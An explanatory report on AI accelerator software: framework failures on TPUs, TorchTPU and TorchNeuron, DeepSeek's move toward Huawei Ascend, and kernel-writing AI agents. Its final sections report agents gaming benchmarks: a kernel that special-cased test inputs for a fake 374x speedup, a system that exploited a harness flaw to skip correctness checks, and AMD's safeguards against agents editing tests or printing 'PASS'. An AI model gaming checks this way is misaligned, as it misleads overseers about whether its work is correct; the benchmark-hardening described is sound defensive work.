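2. They counted how often each one appeared in a large collection of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub.
3. They took the 20 most used functions, plus five at random from each tenth of the ranking. After dropping duplicates and functions they couldn't test, they had 63 for PyTorch, 65 for TensorFlow and 63 for JAX.
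4. They adapted the tests that each framework's own developers had written for these functions, and ran them on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU v3-8.

A function failed completely if it didn't run at all, and partly if only some of its tests ran.

| Framework | Failed wholly or partly on the GPU | Failed wholly or partly on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 5 of 63 (8%) | 28 of 63 (44%) |
| TensorFlow | 14 of 65 (22%) | 19 of 65 (29%) |
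| JAX | 1 of 63 (2%) | 2 of 63 (3%) |

Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's most used functions failed, though the sample was small.

Failures most often occurred because nobody had written a kernel for the operation or for that kind of input. Over 30% of PyTorch's failures involved number formats. A TPU, for example, stores PyTorch's 64-bit numbers in a shorter format. About a fifth of PyTorch's failures on the TPU occurred because the chip's 16-bit format was less precise than the test required, though a neural network might well tolerate the imprecision. Without those cases, PyTorch's failure rate on the TPU would still be about 36%.

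### What the slowdowns measured

All 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU were slower on the TPU, and 35 of them (81.4%) were more than 10 times slower. The median slowdown was about 97 times. The worst case was `torch.argsort`, which finds the order that would sort a list. It took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long.

These figures are a poor guide to how fast a TPU trains a network. PyTorch calls existing kernels on a GPU, but on a TPU it relies on XLA, Google's compiler, which must compile each operation before the chip first runs it. Mince and colleagues averaged three runs of each test and don't mention a warm-up run. If the first run of `torch.argsort` took 2.8 seconds, nearly all of it spent compiling, and the next two took almost no time, the average would be close to 948 milliseconds. They do name repeated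 compiling as one cause of slow results in tests where the size of the data changed.

Their figures for JAX support this explanation, because JAX uses XLA on both chips:

| Time in milliseconds | PyTorch, GPU | PyTorch, TPU | JAX, GPU | JAX, TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up numbers (`sum`) | 0.084 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 18.4 |
| Flipping a table left to right (`fliplr`) | 0.201 | 725 | 64.0 | 11.8 |

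For `sum`, JAX took 750 times as long as PyTorch on the same GPU. The two frameworks' tests may use different inputs, but compiling probably accounts for most of that gap. On the TPU, where both frameworks use the XLA compiler, they took about the same time. For `fliplr`, however, PyTorch was far slower than JAX on the TPU, which suggests that there were other problems with the way PyTorch runs on the TPU.

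Other results also suggest that the tests mostly measured overhead. Checking whether two tables have the same size requires almost no arithmetic, yet it took 7 milliseconds on the TPU and 0.025 milliseconds on the T4 GPU. When Mince and colleagues replaced the T4 with an A100, a much faster GPU, only 28% of PyTorch functions sped up by half or more. A two-dimensional convolution, which took much longer on the T4 (46 milliseconds), was only 1.5 times slower on the TPU.

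A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times, so a few seconds of compiling at the start hardly matter. The wait matters more to a researcher who is still exploring, because every change to the code can require compiling again. These delays come early in a project, when an idea is easiest to abandon.

The failures are stronger evidence than the timings, because a function that doesn't run is a problem however speed is measured. But the failures occurred in software that is now several years old. Mince and colleagues tested PyTorch 1.12, which came out before `torch.compile`, and by October 2026 PyTorch had reached version 2.14.

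### Why JAX moved so easily

Google's engineers built JAX around the XLA compiler from the start. JAX expresses its functions in XLA's basic operations, which XLA turns into instructions for whichever chip the user has. PyTorch's developers wrote their kernels mainly for CUDA, and XLA support came later in a separate package. The same TPU ran 61 of 63 JAX functions without trouble, so software, rather than the chip, probably caused most of PyTorch's failures on it.

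JAX's success rate may overstate what it can do. It has fewer than half as many functions as PyTorch, and a library written for one compiler is likely to leave out functions that the compiler handles badly. Several functions in the sample also just organize data or code and barely use the accelerator.

Mince and colleagues report that 91.8% of JAX functions were faster on the TPU (56 of 61, counting one tie), and they link this to JAX's having been designed with TPUs in mind. But if the timings include compiling, they partly reflect the speed of the compiler and of the ordinary computer that runs it. For instance, creating a seed for random numbers took 1.5 seconds with the GPU and 0.23 seconds with the TPU, though either chip can do the arithmetic in far less time. So the timings don't establish that JAX would train a network faster on Google's chip than on Nvidia's. The failure rates show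 that a framework can run nearly all of its functions on two companies' chips if its designers plan for this early. In JAX's case, that meant depending on a compiler made by one of the two companies.

### PyTorch on TPUs since 2023

Most researchers write their code in PyTorch, so good JAX support for TPUs doesn't help them much. Lee Howes, a Google engineering lead, says in The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier* that "getting access through PyTorch has always been difficult."

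*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's attempt to make PyTorch code easier to run on TPUs. PyTorch users normally work in "eager" mode, where each line runs as soon as the program reaches it, so they can inspect every intermediate result. The older package, PyTorch/XLA, was built around compiling larger sections of a program. It also required every chip in a large job to run exactly the same code. PyTorch programs often break that rule in small ways, for example by having only the first process keep a log, and researchers had to find and remove each exception by hand.

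TorchTPU connects to PyTorch through an interface that PyTorch provides for new kinds of hardware. It offers three versions of eager mode. The first runs one operation at a time and waits for each to finish, which is slow but helps users find errors. The second doesn't wait. The third combines neighboring operations into larger pieces as the program runs, and Google's engineers report that it is 50% to over 100% faster than the second. TorchTPU also stores compiled code for reuse and lets chips run slightly different programs. For full speed, users can call `torch.compile`, which passes the whole calculation to XLA.

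Simpson (2026) writes in *Introducing TorchTPU* that Google developed the software with Meta and released it as open source in October 2026. In their slides, *TorchTPU* (2026), the two companies present moving code from a GPU to a TPU as changing one word, from "cuda" to "tpu". PyTorch has announced that TorchTPU will replace the older package.

The best evidence that TorchTPU works at scale comes from Google's own figures, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). Google tested training on up to 8,000 of its Ironwood TPUs, and a language model with 8 billion weights used up to 52% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed. Software that wasted nine-tenths of the chips' time could not have exceeded 10%, so the severe slowdowns of 2023 don't apply to training this model. But the model is a standard transformer, the design that engineers tune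 first, and 52% is the best result, not an average. A researcher with an unusual method would learn more from a new version of the 2023 test, with a random sample of functions and separate timings for compiling and running.

In April 2026 Basile and colleagues still listed two problems much like those behind the 2023 timings. XLA recompiled whenever the text length or batch size changed, and the first run of an operation was slow. They planned to let one compiled program handle a range of sizes and to supply ready-made kernels for standard operations. The ready-made kernels would make TPUs work more like Nvidia's GPUs, with the same drawback that researchers using non-standard operations would still have to wait for the compiler.

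### Amazon's third version of PyTorch

Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, has similarly produced three separate versions of PyTorch for its chips. The first, from 2019, could only run already-trained models, and it compiled each one in full beforehand. The second, from 2022, added training and used XLA. The third, TorchNeuron, doesn't use XLA and connects to PyTorch through the same interface as TorchTPU. It has its own eager mode and supports `torch.compile`.

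Amazon released TorchNeuron as a public beta on October 19, 2026 (AWS, 2026), one day before the PyTorch announcement of TorchTPU. It runs only on the second and third generations of Trainium. Users of the XLA version have to move their code because Amazon is ending XLA support on those chips after PyTorch 2.9. So a researcher who adapted a program to Trainium in 2023 has to adapt it again, even if they stay with Amazon. Nvidia's promise to keep old CUDA programs working can spare researchers this kind of repeated work.

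Some of the changes in the October release can alter a program's results. When a program converts a 32-bit whole number to 8 bits, which can hold only values from −128 to 127, the new compiler "wraps around" values that don't fit, so 300 becomes 44 (300 minus 256). The old compiler turned 300 into 127, the nearest value it could store. The new behavior matches PyTorch on other hardware, which makes code easier to move, but programs that relied on the old behavior will now give different answers. Amazon also changed the default 8-bit format in two of its matrix multiplication kernels, and warns that this changes the numerical results without causing an error message.

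The same notes show how much a chip's speed can depend on its software version. Trainium served one large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, up to 2.5 times as fast with the October release as with the August release. Anyone who compared Trainium with a GPU in August could have badly underestimated the chip.

### What several stacks cost a large laboratory

Anthropic has long run its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic says this lets it run each job on the chip that suits it best and makes its service more resilient. But engineers have to tune and check the models separately for each platform to give users equally good answers on all three.

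In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's explanation, which was that three faults had overlapped:

| Fault | Where it arose | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different length of text | Routing between servers | 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31 |
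| A wrong setting caused errors while the model was choosing words | TPU servers | Two Opus models on August 25–28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2 |
| The compiler produced faulty code for one operation | XLA on TPUs | Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

The compiler fault affected "approximate top-*k*", a fast way to find the most likely next tokens without ranking the full vocabulary. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces it to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit format that TPUs use can round close numbers to the same value, so 1.001 and 1.003 both become 1. If one part of a program ranks tokens by the rounded scores and another by the exact ones, they can rank different tokens first. Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation.

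The routing error had nothing to do with differences between chips, and a company that used only TPUs could have had the other two faults. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, thought the real failing was a lack of automated tests for small pieces of the code. But the mixture of platforms made the faults harder to find. According to Anthropic, each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The company also has to check every infrastructure change on all its platforms. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, which is part of one of the chip suppliers, wondered whether the flexibility of using several platforms was worth the slower development and the effect on customers.

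Anthropic evidently thinks supporting several platforms is worth the cost, because it has since agreed to use large numbers of AMD's chips as well. That cost, like the cost of leaving CUDA, matters little to a company of Anthropic's size, but most university groups could not afford to check their results on three platforms.

Compiler faults like this one are a particular risk for unusual research ideas. Roune, who led the software work on the third generation of TPUs, considers XLA the best-tested compiler in AI. He thinks the fault was missed because approximate top-*k* was a new operation that hadn't been tested enough. Unusual methods use more operations of this kind. A missing kernel produces an error message, but if an operation returns slightly wrong numbers, the experiment finishes with disappointing accuracy and the researcher may conclude that the idea was bad. This can happen with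 Nvidia's software too, but more people use it, so somebody else is more likely to have found the bug first.

### A second stack or a second lottery

Another company's chips widen the choice of research ideas only if they are good at different things from GPUs. TPUs, like GPUs, are best at multiplying dense matrices. Capsule networks ran badly on both, and matrices with scattered zeros would be a problem for both. TPUs do have separate units, called SparseCores, for work that jumps around in memory, such as looking up entries in very large tables. SparseCores might help some methods that GPUs handle poorly, but Google built them for a few known tasks, and Basile and colleagues give no results for unusual models.

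TPUs also run some model designs more efficiently than others. Transformers split attention into parallel "heads", and many models fix the size of each head at 64 numbers, as the original transformer did. Current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at sizes of 128 or 256. A head of 64 fills only a quarter of a unit that handles 256 numbers at once along that dimension. Basile and colleagues advise users to get the model running first and then redesign such parts. This is sensible engineering, but it slightly changes the model the researcher set out to test. Tailoring models to one chip also makes comparisons between chips unreliable. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that developers usually optimize a model for one platform, so its speed on another may not reflect what the other chip can do.

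A compiler can also put ideas at a disadvantage. Mince and colleagues give the example of data pruning, which saves work by dropping training examples that the network has little to learn from. Dropping half of a batch of 512 examples should cut the arithmetic by about half. PyTorch on a GPU can process the smaller batch, but software that requires every batch to be the same size has to fill the gaps with zeros, so the method saves no arithmetic. Compiling for a range of sizes, as Google plans, would remove much of this disadvantage without changing the chip.

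Custom kernels remain the biggest obstacle. TorchTPU accepts kernels written in JAX or in Pallas, Google's kernel language, while Trainium has its own language, NKI. A researcher whose method needs its own kernel may therefore have to write it three times, for Nvidia's GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. Chip makers do some of this work, but mainly for methods that have already succeeded. Amazon's October release added 25 experimental kernels, many of them for parts of well-known open models. Two of those parts, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, are recurrent layers, so a second chip maker is now working on recurrence, but only after large companies had adopted it.

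For models built from standard operations, TorchTPU and TorchNeuron could let researchers choose suppliers much more freely, which would make ordinary work less dependent on CUDA. Researchers with unusual methods would gain more from a kernel language that works on every chip. Google's engineers are working on support for Helion, one candidate from the PyTorch project. Even then, someone would have to tune the kernels for each chip, and methods that need something other than dense matrix multiplication would still run slowly on all of them.

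## Chinese laboratories working with limited access to Nvidia chips

A company that finds TPUs or Trainium too much trouble can usually go back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories have had less choice since 2022, when the US government began restricting which chips Nvidia could sell them. Their experience is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when researchers can't simply stay with the dominant chip. But US controls also make it harder for Chinese companies to manufacture advanced chips, so if laboratories were slow to leave Nvidia, the cause could be CUDA, the quality of the alternatives, or a shortage of them.

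### What Nvidia could sell

In October 2022 the US barred sales of the A100 and H100 to China without a license. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, and the US stopped those sales too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which had fast memory but only about 15% of the H100's rated speed for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The US halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

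Chips remained scarce in 2026. In May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. His remarks leaked in July, and 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) collects the main ones. 李 and 温's *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (2026) reports that institutional investors in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript was genuine. But 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that speech-recognition software produced the text, that its numbers may be wrong, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In October, Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) still said that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

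### Designing around slow links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the chip's limits affected the design. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between GPUs in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with US rules. In practice, a GPU could send about 160 gigabytes per second to another GPU in its server and about 40 to a GPU in a different server.

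This is awkward for a mixture-of-experts model, which has to send each token to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it. Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 has 256 experts, and the router picks eight per token. If the experts are spread evenly over eight servers and a token's eight experts are all in different servers, the token has to cross the slow network eight times.

DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the GPUs there pass it on over their faster links. This halves the traffic in the worst case, but it means the export rule also affected which experts the model uses. If a token's eighth-best expert is in a fifth server, the router has to use a lower-scoring expert in one of the first four.

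*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the company's next major model, says that DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit after redesigning how the chips divide the work. V4 splits the experts into small groups. While a chip computes one group, it receives the tokens for the next and sends out the results of the previous one, so the transfers add little time. DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. For ordinary inference, meaning running a trained model, it was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap.

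V3's data transfers also used up computing capacity. Zhao and colleagues report that training used up to 20 of an H800's 132 multiprocessors to move data. DeepSeek's engineers wrote parts of the transfer code with custom instructions in PTX, one level below CUDA code, so that it would interfere less with the other multiprocessors. PTX is part of Nvidia's platform, so this work tied DeepSeek more closely to Nvidia's chips, although some press accounts described it as bypassing CUDA.

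### Training with 8-bit numbers

According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was also the first large open model trained with 8-bit numbers. Such numbers cover a narrow range, and one common format can't store anything above 448 or, apart from zero, much below 0.002. Programs therefore divide a table of numbers by a scaling factor to make it fit. If most entries are around 0.005 and one is 4,480, dividing everything by 10 makes the large entry fit but turns the small ones into about 0.0005, which rounds to zero.

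DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations, and each block of 128 × 128 weights, its own scaling factor, so an extreme value can reduce precision only within its own group. Precision is also lost when the chip adds up the products, because the H800's tensor cores keep only 13 binary digits after the leading one. Adding 0.9 to 8,192, for example, gives 8,192. DeepSeek therefore sent partial sums to the chip's ordinary cores, which add more precisely, although this required extra data movement. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, accuracy fell by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit training.

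Zhao and colleagues give memory and cost as their reasons for this choice. The export rules don't explain it, because they left the H800's tensor cores much like the H100's, and an American laboratory with H100s would have met the same rounding problems. Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers to apply the scaling factors inside the tensor cores, and they cite Nvidia's Blackwell generation as an example.

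DeepSeek's V3 also compresses the keys and values that a transformer stores while it generates text. They take up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. Any company would want this saving, though it matters more to one that can't buy more chips. Liang told investors that cheaper computation lets DeepSeek train larger models on the chips it has, and that he wants its models to be affordable and to run on Chinese hardware.

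### Ascend and CANN

The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips is Ascend, Huawei's family of accelerators. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the design. Each core combines a "cube" unit, which multiplies matrices, with a "vector" unit for operations that treat each number separately. Another unit moves data between the levels of memory. Ascend is not a GPU, but like GPUs and TPUs it is fastest on dense blocks of numbers.

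CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It includes a library of kernels, a compiler and HCCL, which passes results between chips as Nvidia's NCCL does. The torch_npu add-on connects PyTorch's operations to CANN's kernels. In August 2025, Huawei said it would make CANN open source. In September 2026, Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*, reports that Guo put less weight on Huawei's own models than on making any large model run efficiently on Ascend.

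Outside developers have begun to use Huawei's CANN platform. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, Lee and colleagues counted about 130 accepted changes for CANN, about a sixth as many as for CUDA. CANN versions made up 6.3% of the downloads labeled by hardware type, slightly more than AMD's 5.5%. But software support for Huawei's chips often trails support for Nvidia's. The Ascend add-on for vLLM replaces large parts of the original program, and *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* reports that it has only some of the features available with CUDA, depending on the version.

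Only a fraction of the chips and memory stacks for the Ascend 950 meet Huawei's targets, so Huawei sells it in many variants and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. This complicates kernel tuning, because a tile size that suits one variant may be a poor choice for another. The variant that Shan and Patel tested had 28 cube cores and 56 vector cores.

### Attempts to train on Ascend

Huawei showed in 2025 that its Ascend chips could be used for large-scale training. In May its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using 30% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed. Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory, released an image generator called GLM-Image in January 2026 and said it had done all the training on Ascend. Both cases are limited as evidence, because Huawei could put the engineers who built the chip to work on Pangu, and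 an image generator is a smaller undertaking than a leading language model.

DeepSeek's experience was worse, though the evidence comes from the press rather than a technical report. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers in its office, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The reported problems were instability, slow links between chips and inferior software, so CUDA's lead was at most part of the cause.

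In 2026 researchers got further with post-training, the shorter stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a huge body of text. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's announcement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained DeepSeek's largest V4 model, adjusting all 1.6 trillion of its weights. A technical paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes what is probably the same project. Its team cut the running time of an ordinary matrix-multiplication kernel by 6.55% just by choosing better tile sizes, so even the most important operation on Ascend still had room for easy gains. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chips had succeeded at inference but still struggled with training.

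DeepSeek probably did most of V4's original training on Nvidia chips. The technical report describes checking new kernels against hand-written CUDA versions, and the company first released its combined mixture-of-experts kernel in CUDA. DeepSeek may train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips instead. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to a Chinese newspaper's unnamed industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, notes that this would extend a partnership that has so far centered on inference.

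### TileLang

To use two companies' chips, DeepSeek needs kernels for both. It writes many of them in TileLang, an open-source language developed by a team at Peking University. As in Triton, a programmer describes what happens to whole tiles of numbers and leaves the compiler to divide the work among threads. Steps such as copying a tile onto the chip or multiplying two tiles don't depend on features unique to Nvidia's chips, so a compiler for Ascend can in principle turn the same description into instructions for the cube and vector units. TileLang also lets programmers specify details such as how a tile is laid out in memory.

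*DeepSeek-V4* reports that the engineers used fused TileLang kernels to replace most of the hundreds of small PyTorch operations that the model's design would otherwise have required. They also used TileLang to try out new variants of attention quickly, and they improved the language itself. Checking the shapes and formats of a kernel's inputs in Python took tens or hundreds of microseconds, longer than many small kernels take to run, so they moved the checks into generated code that takes less than one microsecond. They also added a theorem prover that can establish facts about a kernel's memory addresses, such as that they never go out of bounds, which lets the compiler apply optimizations that would otherwise be unsafe.

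Liang told investors that CUDA's competitive advantage was "rapidly" eroding, partly because AI can now write code and partly because TileLang lets engineers quickly rewrite the software Nvidia has built up. He expected Chinese chips to lose their reputation for poor software within a year. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and for its main kernel libraries. *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026) notes that these tools still depend on Huawei's software because they build on its CANN platform.

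The release supports Liang's forecast, but the shared language did not remove all duplicate work. DeepSeek still published separate Ascend versions of its matrix-multiplication library, DeepGEMM, and of DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts.

### The price of the move

If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend in 2027, it will have moved its most demanding work off Nvidia about five years after the first US restrictions and two years after the reported failure. Limited chip supply accounts for some of that time. Liang said in May that production capacity, rather than software, was now the bottleneck. He was speaking to investors and had a stake in Huawei's success, but Shan and Patel also call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed".

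Most of the remaining cost is in the hardware. Liang estimated that it takes four Ascend 950s to match one Nvidia GB200 or GB300, and that the Huawei systems arrive two years later. He expected to use a Huawei chip for at most three years and an Nvidia chip for five, because older Huawei chips would use too much electricity. On those figures, replacing one Nvidia chip over its full life takes nearly seven Huawei chips. He also thought that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. 虎嗅网's summary mentions 16,000 Huawei chips for DeepSeek, 8% of the 200,000.

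Limited access to Nvidia chips changed how DeepSeek built its models much more than which kind of model it built. V4 is still a mixture-of-experts transformer, and its sparse attention reads neighboring tokens in blocks, which GPUs handle efficiently. On a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for keys and values. These savings come from doing less of the same kind of calculation. Moving to Ascend chips gives DeepSeek little reason to try a different kind, since they also work best with dense matrices.

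DeepSeek and Huawei may now be fitting their products to each other. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reports that DeepSeek is influencing the design of Huawei's future chips. In the V4 report, DeepSeek also makes requests to chip makers in general. It calculates that V4's larger model needs one gigabyte per second of link speed between chips for every 6.1 trillion operations per second of arithmetic. A chip that does 2,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs about 326 gigabytes per second, and DeepSeek sees little benefit in going much beyond that. It also proposes replacing a standard function in the expert layers with one that needs no exponentials or division. A chip designed this way would suit V4 very well, but models that exchanged more data between chips or relied heavily on exponentials would run less well on it.

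## AI agents that write chip software

Liang Wenfeng expected CUDA's advantage to erode partly because AI can now write code. If a model can write a good kernel for any chip within hours, leaving Nvidia should become much cheaper, and a researcher with an unusual idea may no longer need a specialist to write its kernels.

AI agents that write chip software could make leaving CUDA worthwhile for much smaller users. In an invented example, a rival chip has 70% of the price and 90% of the speed of Nvidia's, and switching to it costs $5 million. The switch saves money only for a user who would otherwise spend more than about $22.5 million on computing. If agents cut the switching cost to $50,000, the threshold drops to $225,000, and a research group that spends $500,000 would gain by leaving. But if the agents' kernels reach only 70% of Nvidia's speed, the slower speed cancels out the lower price,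 and the group saves nothing even if the kernels cost nothing to write.

### How an agent writes a kernel

An agent is a language model that can run programs and act on the results. To write a kernel, it needs a reference, which is a correct but possibly slow version of the operation, usually a few lines of PyTorch. The agent then

1. writes a kernel that should give the same results,
2. compiles it and corrects any errors,
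3. runs the kernel and the reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs,
4. times both, and
5. revises the kernel and tries again.

Many agents can work at once because no human has to judge each attempt, but they all need chips to test on. Shan and colleagues write that an AMD engineer working on software for large clusters used to need a couple of servers, but can now run dozens of agents that each need GPUs. AMD's programmers were already short of GPUs.

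The procedure also rewards anything that improves the score, so a useless kernel can score very well if the comparison of outputs is loose or the reference is slower than it should be.

### KernelBench

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned this task into a benchmark of 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations that a good kernel would fuse, and 50 full models. One of the full models is an LSTM, a classical recurrent network, according to *STARK* (2025), which describes a team of agents for the same task. KernelBench's score, fast*ₚ*, is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch. If 30 of 100 kernels are correct and faster than PyTorch, and 10 of those are more than twice as fast, fast₁ is 30% and fast₂ is 10%. In February 2025 the best models matched PyTorch in fewer than 20% of cases, though their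 results improved when they could see how earlier attempts had run.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, ran seven newer models under stricter rules on an Nvidia H200. Each model wrote five CUDA kernels per problem without seeing any results, and the fastest correct one counted. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored:

| Type of problem | Solved correctly | Faster than PyTorch | Average speed (PyTorch = 1) |
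|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 99.0% | 52.0% | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 99.0% | 64.9% | 0.85 |
| Full models | 96.0% | 32.0% | 0.92 |

The averages are geometric means, so a kernel that is twice as fast as PyTorch and one that is half as fast cancel out. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half of all problems, but its slow kernels pulled its average down to 0.88. An engineer would keep PyTorch's version wherever the model's kernel was slower, so the average understates how useful the model is. The tests also took place in May 2026 and gave the models no feedback, so the scores are a low estimate of what agents can do now.

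Speed was much harder to achieve than correctness. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 99% of the chains correctly, but its kernels averaged 0.65 times PyTorch's speed.

### Speedups that were not real

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system of agents. The company said the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers ran some of the code and found that one supposedly very fast kernel was slower than PyTorch. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing program, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and corrected its claims.

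Models still produce such kernels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe one that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that changes only negative numbers. KernelBench's standard test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so ReLU does not change them. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether its input was the size of the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed the test with a measured speedup of 374 times.

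To catch such shortcuts, they added three more versions of each input: three times as large, a hundredth as large, and with the sign reversed. They also corrected the comparison with PyTorch. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on an Nvidia GPU's ordinary cores, but a one-line setting moves the work to the tensor cores, which are up to eight times as fast but slightly less precise. A generated kernel that just called Nvidia's own library with this setting had looked like a major improvement.

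On chains of operations, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.67 times PyTorch's speed under the old rules. The faster setting for PyTorch reduced that to 0.88, and the extra inputs reduced it to 0.85. Across all problems, the average fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Earlier claims that models beat PyTorch on average therefore need rechecking if they rely on the old comparison.

Other test settings were also loose. *The FM Agent* (2025), a test of another kernel-writing system, cut the allowed numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and timed each kernel over 128 runs instead of 10. A kernel that returned 1.009 instead of 1 would have passed under the 0.01 limit.

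### Agents at Meta, AMD and Anthropic

Companies have stronger reasons than benchmark designers to check that a kernel works, because they have to use it. Meta runs Nvidia and AMD GPUs alongside its own MTIA chips, partly to avoid depending on one supplier (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, 2026). Its engineers reported in *KernelEvolve* (2025) that agents wrote correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on all three kinds of chip and cut development time from weeks to hours. This is especially valuable for MTIA, because few people outside Meta have reason to write kernels for it.

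AMD has built its own agent, GEAK, which writes kernels in three languages, including Triton and HIP, AMD's language similar to CUDA. According to AMD's *GEAK V3*, the agent plans its work, finds the relevant tests and draws on a database of expert knowledge. A companion program called Hyperloom examines a model in use, finds the kernels that slow it down most and assigns agents to speed them up. It keeps a new kernel only if the whole system gets faster. Shan and colleagues report that one rewritten matrix multiplication sped up a full workload on the MI355X by 21.8%. On the grouped multiplications that mixture-of-experts models need, GEAK's gains stalled at about 10%.

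Much of AMD's work went into preventing false results. An earlier version of GEAK sometimes timed the original kernel instead of the agent's. AMD's tools now discard any changes an agent makes to the test files and flag programs that only print "PASS". They also ban certain libraries so that an agent can't submit one of AMD's ready-made kernels as its own.

Agents have made small teams more productive, too. SemiAnalysis used them to get new Chinese models running on AMD's and Nvidia's chips as soon as the models came out. Its analysts say a team of "2.5 engineers" could not have worked that fast three to six months earlier. Some of the fixes are now part of vLLM, a program for serving models.

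Anthropic has made the most ambitious claim. In a presentation to investors before its stock market listing in November 2026, the company said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had written or ported nearly all the kernels needed to run Claude on AMD's MI355X. Tom Brown, the head of computing, said this took three days with "basically no human intervention", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026). The work usually takes 6 to 12 months, according to the slides, and dozens of engineers, according to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026).

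A footnote limits the claim to prompt processing for one model, at a "useful" level of performance. Prompt processing is when a model reads its input, and it consists largely of big matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU. Generating the answer depends much more on memory speed, so it needs different kernels, and training needs still others. If the 6 to 12 months covers all of that work, the comparison with three days is unfair. Anthropic also didn't say how fast "useful" is, and a cheaper chip saves money only if it runs fast enough.

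The investor presentation probably describes the same work Brown described in July, when Claude got the company's software running on AMD chips over a weekend. According to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, Brown said one engineer left Claude to work on a rack of AMD chips and by Monday had a chart showing performance rising throughout the weekend. So the three days included some tuning as well as getting the model to run.

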